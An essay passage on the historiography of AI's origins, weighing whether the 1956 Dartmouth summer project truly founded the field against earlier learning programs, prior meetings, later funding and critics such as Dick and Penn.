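It is also debatable whether the Logic Theorist came first. Aalto University's *AI and Generative Models* places it at the foundation of symbolic AI, and its position there is strong. But Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark had already simulated a small learning network on a computer, and McCarthy and colleagues named them in the proposal. Samuel's checkers program was also learning from its games before the meeting. Mendon-Plasek (2023), in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, studies three cases from the early 1950s in which researchers wanted machines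 to learn to handle unforeseen data. He complains that historians have paid little attention to machine learning of this period. The first work in AI did not come from Dartmouth in any case, and it also predates the Logic Theorist if learning programs count as AI.

The program also suggests that AI did not break completely with cybernetics. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Normand quotes a description of it as an "error-controlled feedback machine" that compared its current state with its goal and chose an operation to reduce the difference. This description better fits the General Problem Solver, which Newell, Simon and Shaw developed next, but the same principle appears in Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's account of the torpedo.

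### The people and the programme

Researchers had met to discuss the emerging field before the Dartmouth summer project, although Dartmouth's admissions website calls the project "the world's first academic conclave" on the subject. Wikipedia cites two earlier examples, the Macy conferences and a 1951 meeting in Paris where Wiener, Ashby and Walter were among those who discussed calculating machines and human thought. A session on learning machines in Los Angeles in March 1955 was even closer to the Dartmouth agenda. Newell spoke there about a chess machine, Oliver Selfridge about recognising patterns, and Farley and Clark presented their network. Newell and Selfridge went to Dartmouth the following year.

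The standard account is better supported by what followed the Dartmouth project. Four of the participants built three of the most influential AI laboratories, according to The Dartmouth. McCarthy and Minsky worked together at MIT, McCarthy then set up a laboratory at Stanford, and Newell and Simon made what is now Carnegie Mellon University the third centre. These laboratories trained many of the next generation of researchers. No comparable group of AI laboratories grew out of the Paris meeting or the Los Angeles session, so a historian could reasonably choose Dartmouth as the point where scattered projects began to turn into a profession.

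But it is hard to say how much the summer itself contributed. Newell and Simon were already partners, and McCarthy and Minsky had known each other since graduate school at Princeton. Money probably mattered more than the meeting. ARPA's 1963 grant for Project MAC, which Law describes in his MIT paper, was more than 250 times as large as the Rockefeller grant, although it also paid for other computing research. The defenders can plausibly reply that a recognised name and group of leaders made it easier for ARPA to decide whom to fund, but it would take evidence from ARPA's files to show that Dartmouth made the difference.

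The programme also lasted, in that researchers still study language, search, neural networks and abstraction. McCarthy and colleagues did not invent these topics, and they acknowledged earlier work on several, listing previous researchers on neuron nets and mentioning partial results on complexity by Shannon and McCarthy. Penn credits a later document, Minsky's 1961 survey "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence", with setting the research agenda for the next two decades. Minsky divided the subject into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction, and related existing programs to each. A newcomer could learn much more from the survey than from the 1955 proposal about which problems to work on and what others had tried.

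### The historians' objections

For a long time, mostly AI researchers told the history of their field. One of them, Newell (1983), wrote in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* that he expected "real histories" to come later. Dick's is one of these. She argues that standard accounts overstate the importance of both the workshop and the symbolic approach associated with it. In the 1970s, for example, Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford held that expertise depends more on what people know than on how they reason, and he and others built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and encoding their knowledge. Most current systems learn to make predictions from data, and their designers seldom try to copy human reasoning. In Dick's view, these systems share little with the early symbolic programs except the name "artificial intelligence".

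Dick also argues that people keep changing their minds about what intelligence is. In the eighteenth century, they admired rapid arithmetic as a sign of mathematical genius. By the mid-nineteenth century, they saw it as mechanical work, suitable for poorly trained clerks and later for machines. So the history of AI is part of a longer history of what people have counted as intelligent, and 1955 is an arbitrary place to start.

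The proposal answers part of this criticism. Neuron nets were one of its seven topics, and both Minsky and Rochester had worked on them, so a modern neural network is not foreign to what the organisers planned. Dick's criticism applies better to the symbolic research that dominated afterwards. Her point about the goal is stronger, because the conjecture was about simulating intelligence, and many engineers today are content with a system that does a task well by any means. The argument about arithmetic weakens the standard account less. Ideas of disease have also changed greatly, but historians can still say when a medical specialty was organised and by whom.

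*An introduction to the history of AI*, whose editors include Law's supervisor Staley, goes further by asking which histories make it sensible to put such different technologies and institutions under one label. It traces AI to management techniques that go back to the sixteenth century, though its aim is not to replace Dartmouth with an earlier origin. One of its best examples is that Soviet researchers in the 1970s used "AI" for work that Americans mostly called human–computer interaction. If the field's boundaries varied by country, the Dartmouth group cannot have settled them for everyone.

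Penn, also an editor, objects to the idea that AI began from nothing. In *Animo nullius* he compares AI's claim to the mind with *terra nullius*, the legal fiction that colonised land had belonged to nobody. The comparison identifies a real fault in the founding story, which leaves out people the organisers themselves cited. But it is strained as an account of 1956, because settlers kept inhabitants from using the land they took, while McCarthy did not stop psychologists or cyberneticians from studying thought.

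The defenders have a good reply to the editors as well. Five centuries of management may help to explain why governments and companies wanted machines that could make decisions, but they also contributed to accounting, logistics and much else. They cannot explain why a small group of Americans began to call themselves AI researchers in the late 1950s. The editors themselves place the field's "formal inception and naming" in research for the American defence establishment. That description fits RAND and the later ARPA laboratories better than the Dartmouth summer project, which the private Rockefeller Foundation paid for, although the editors regard the foundation as close to the makers of US foreign policy.

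Law's published text supports the critics on one small point. His Bell Labs paper dates the connectionist school of AI to the "early to mid-twentieth century", so he applies the term "AI" to work that began before anyone used it. He mentions the date in passing while defining neural networks and draws no conclusion from it about Dartmouth.
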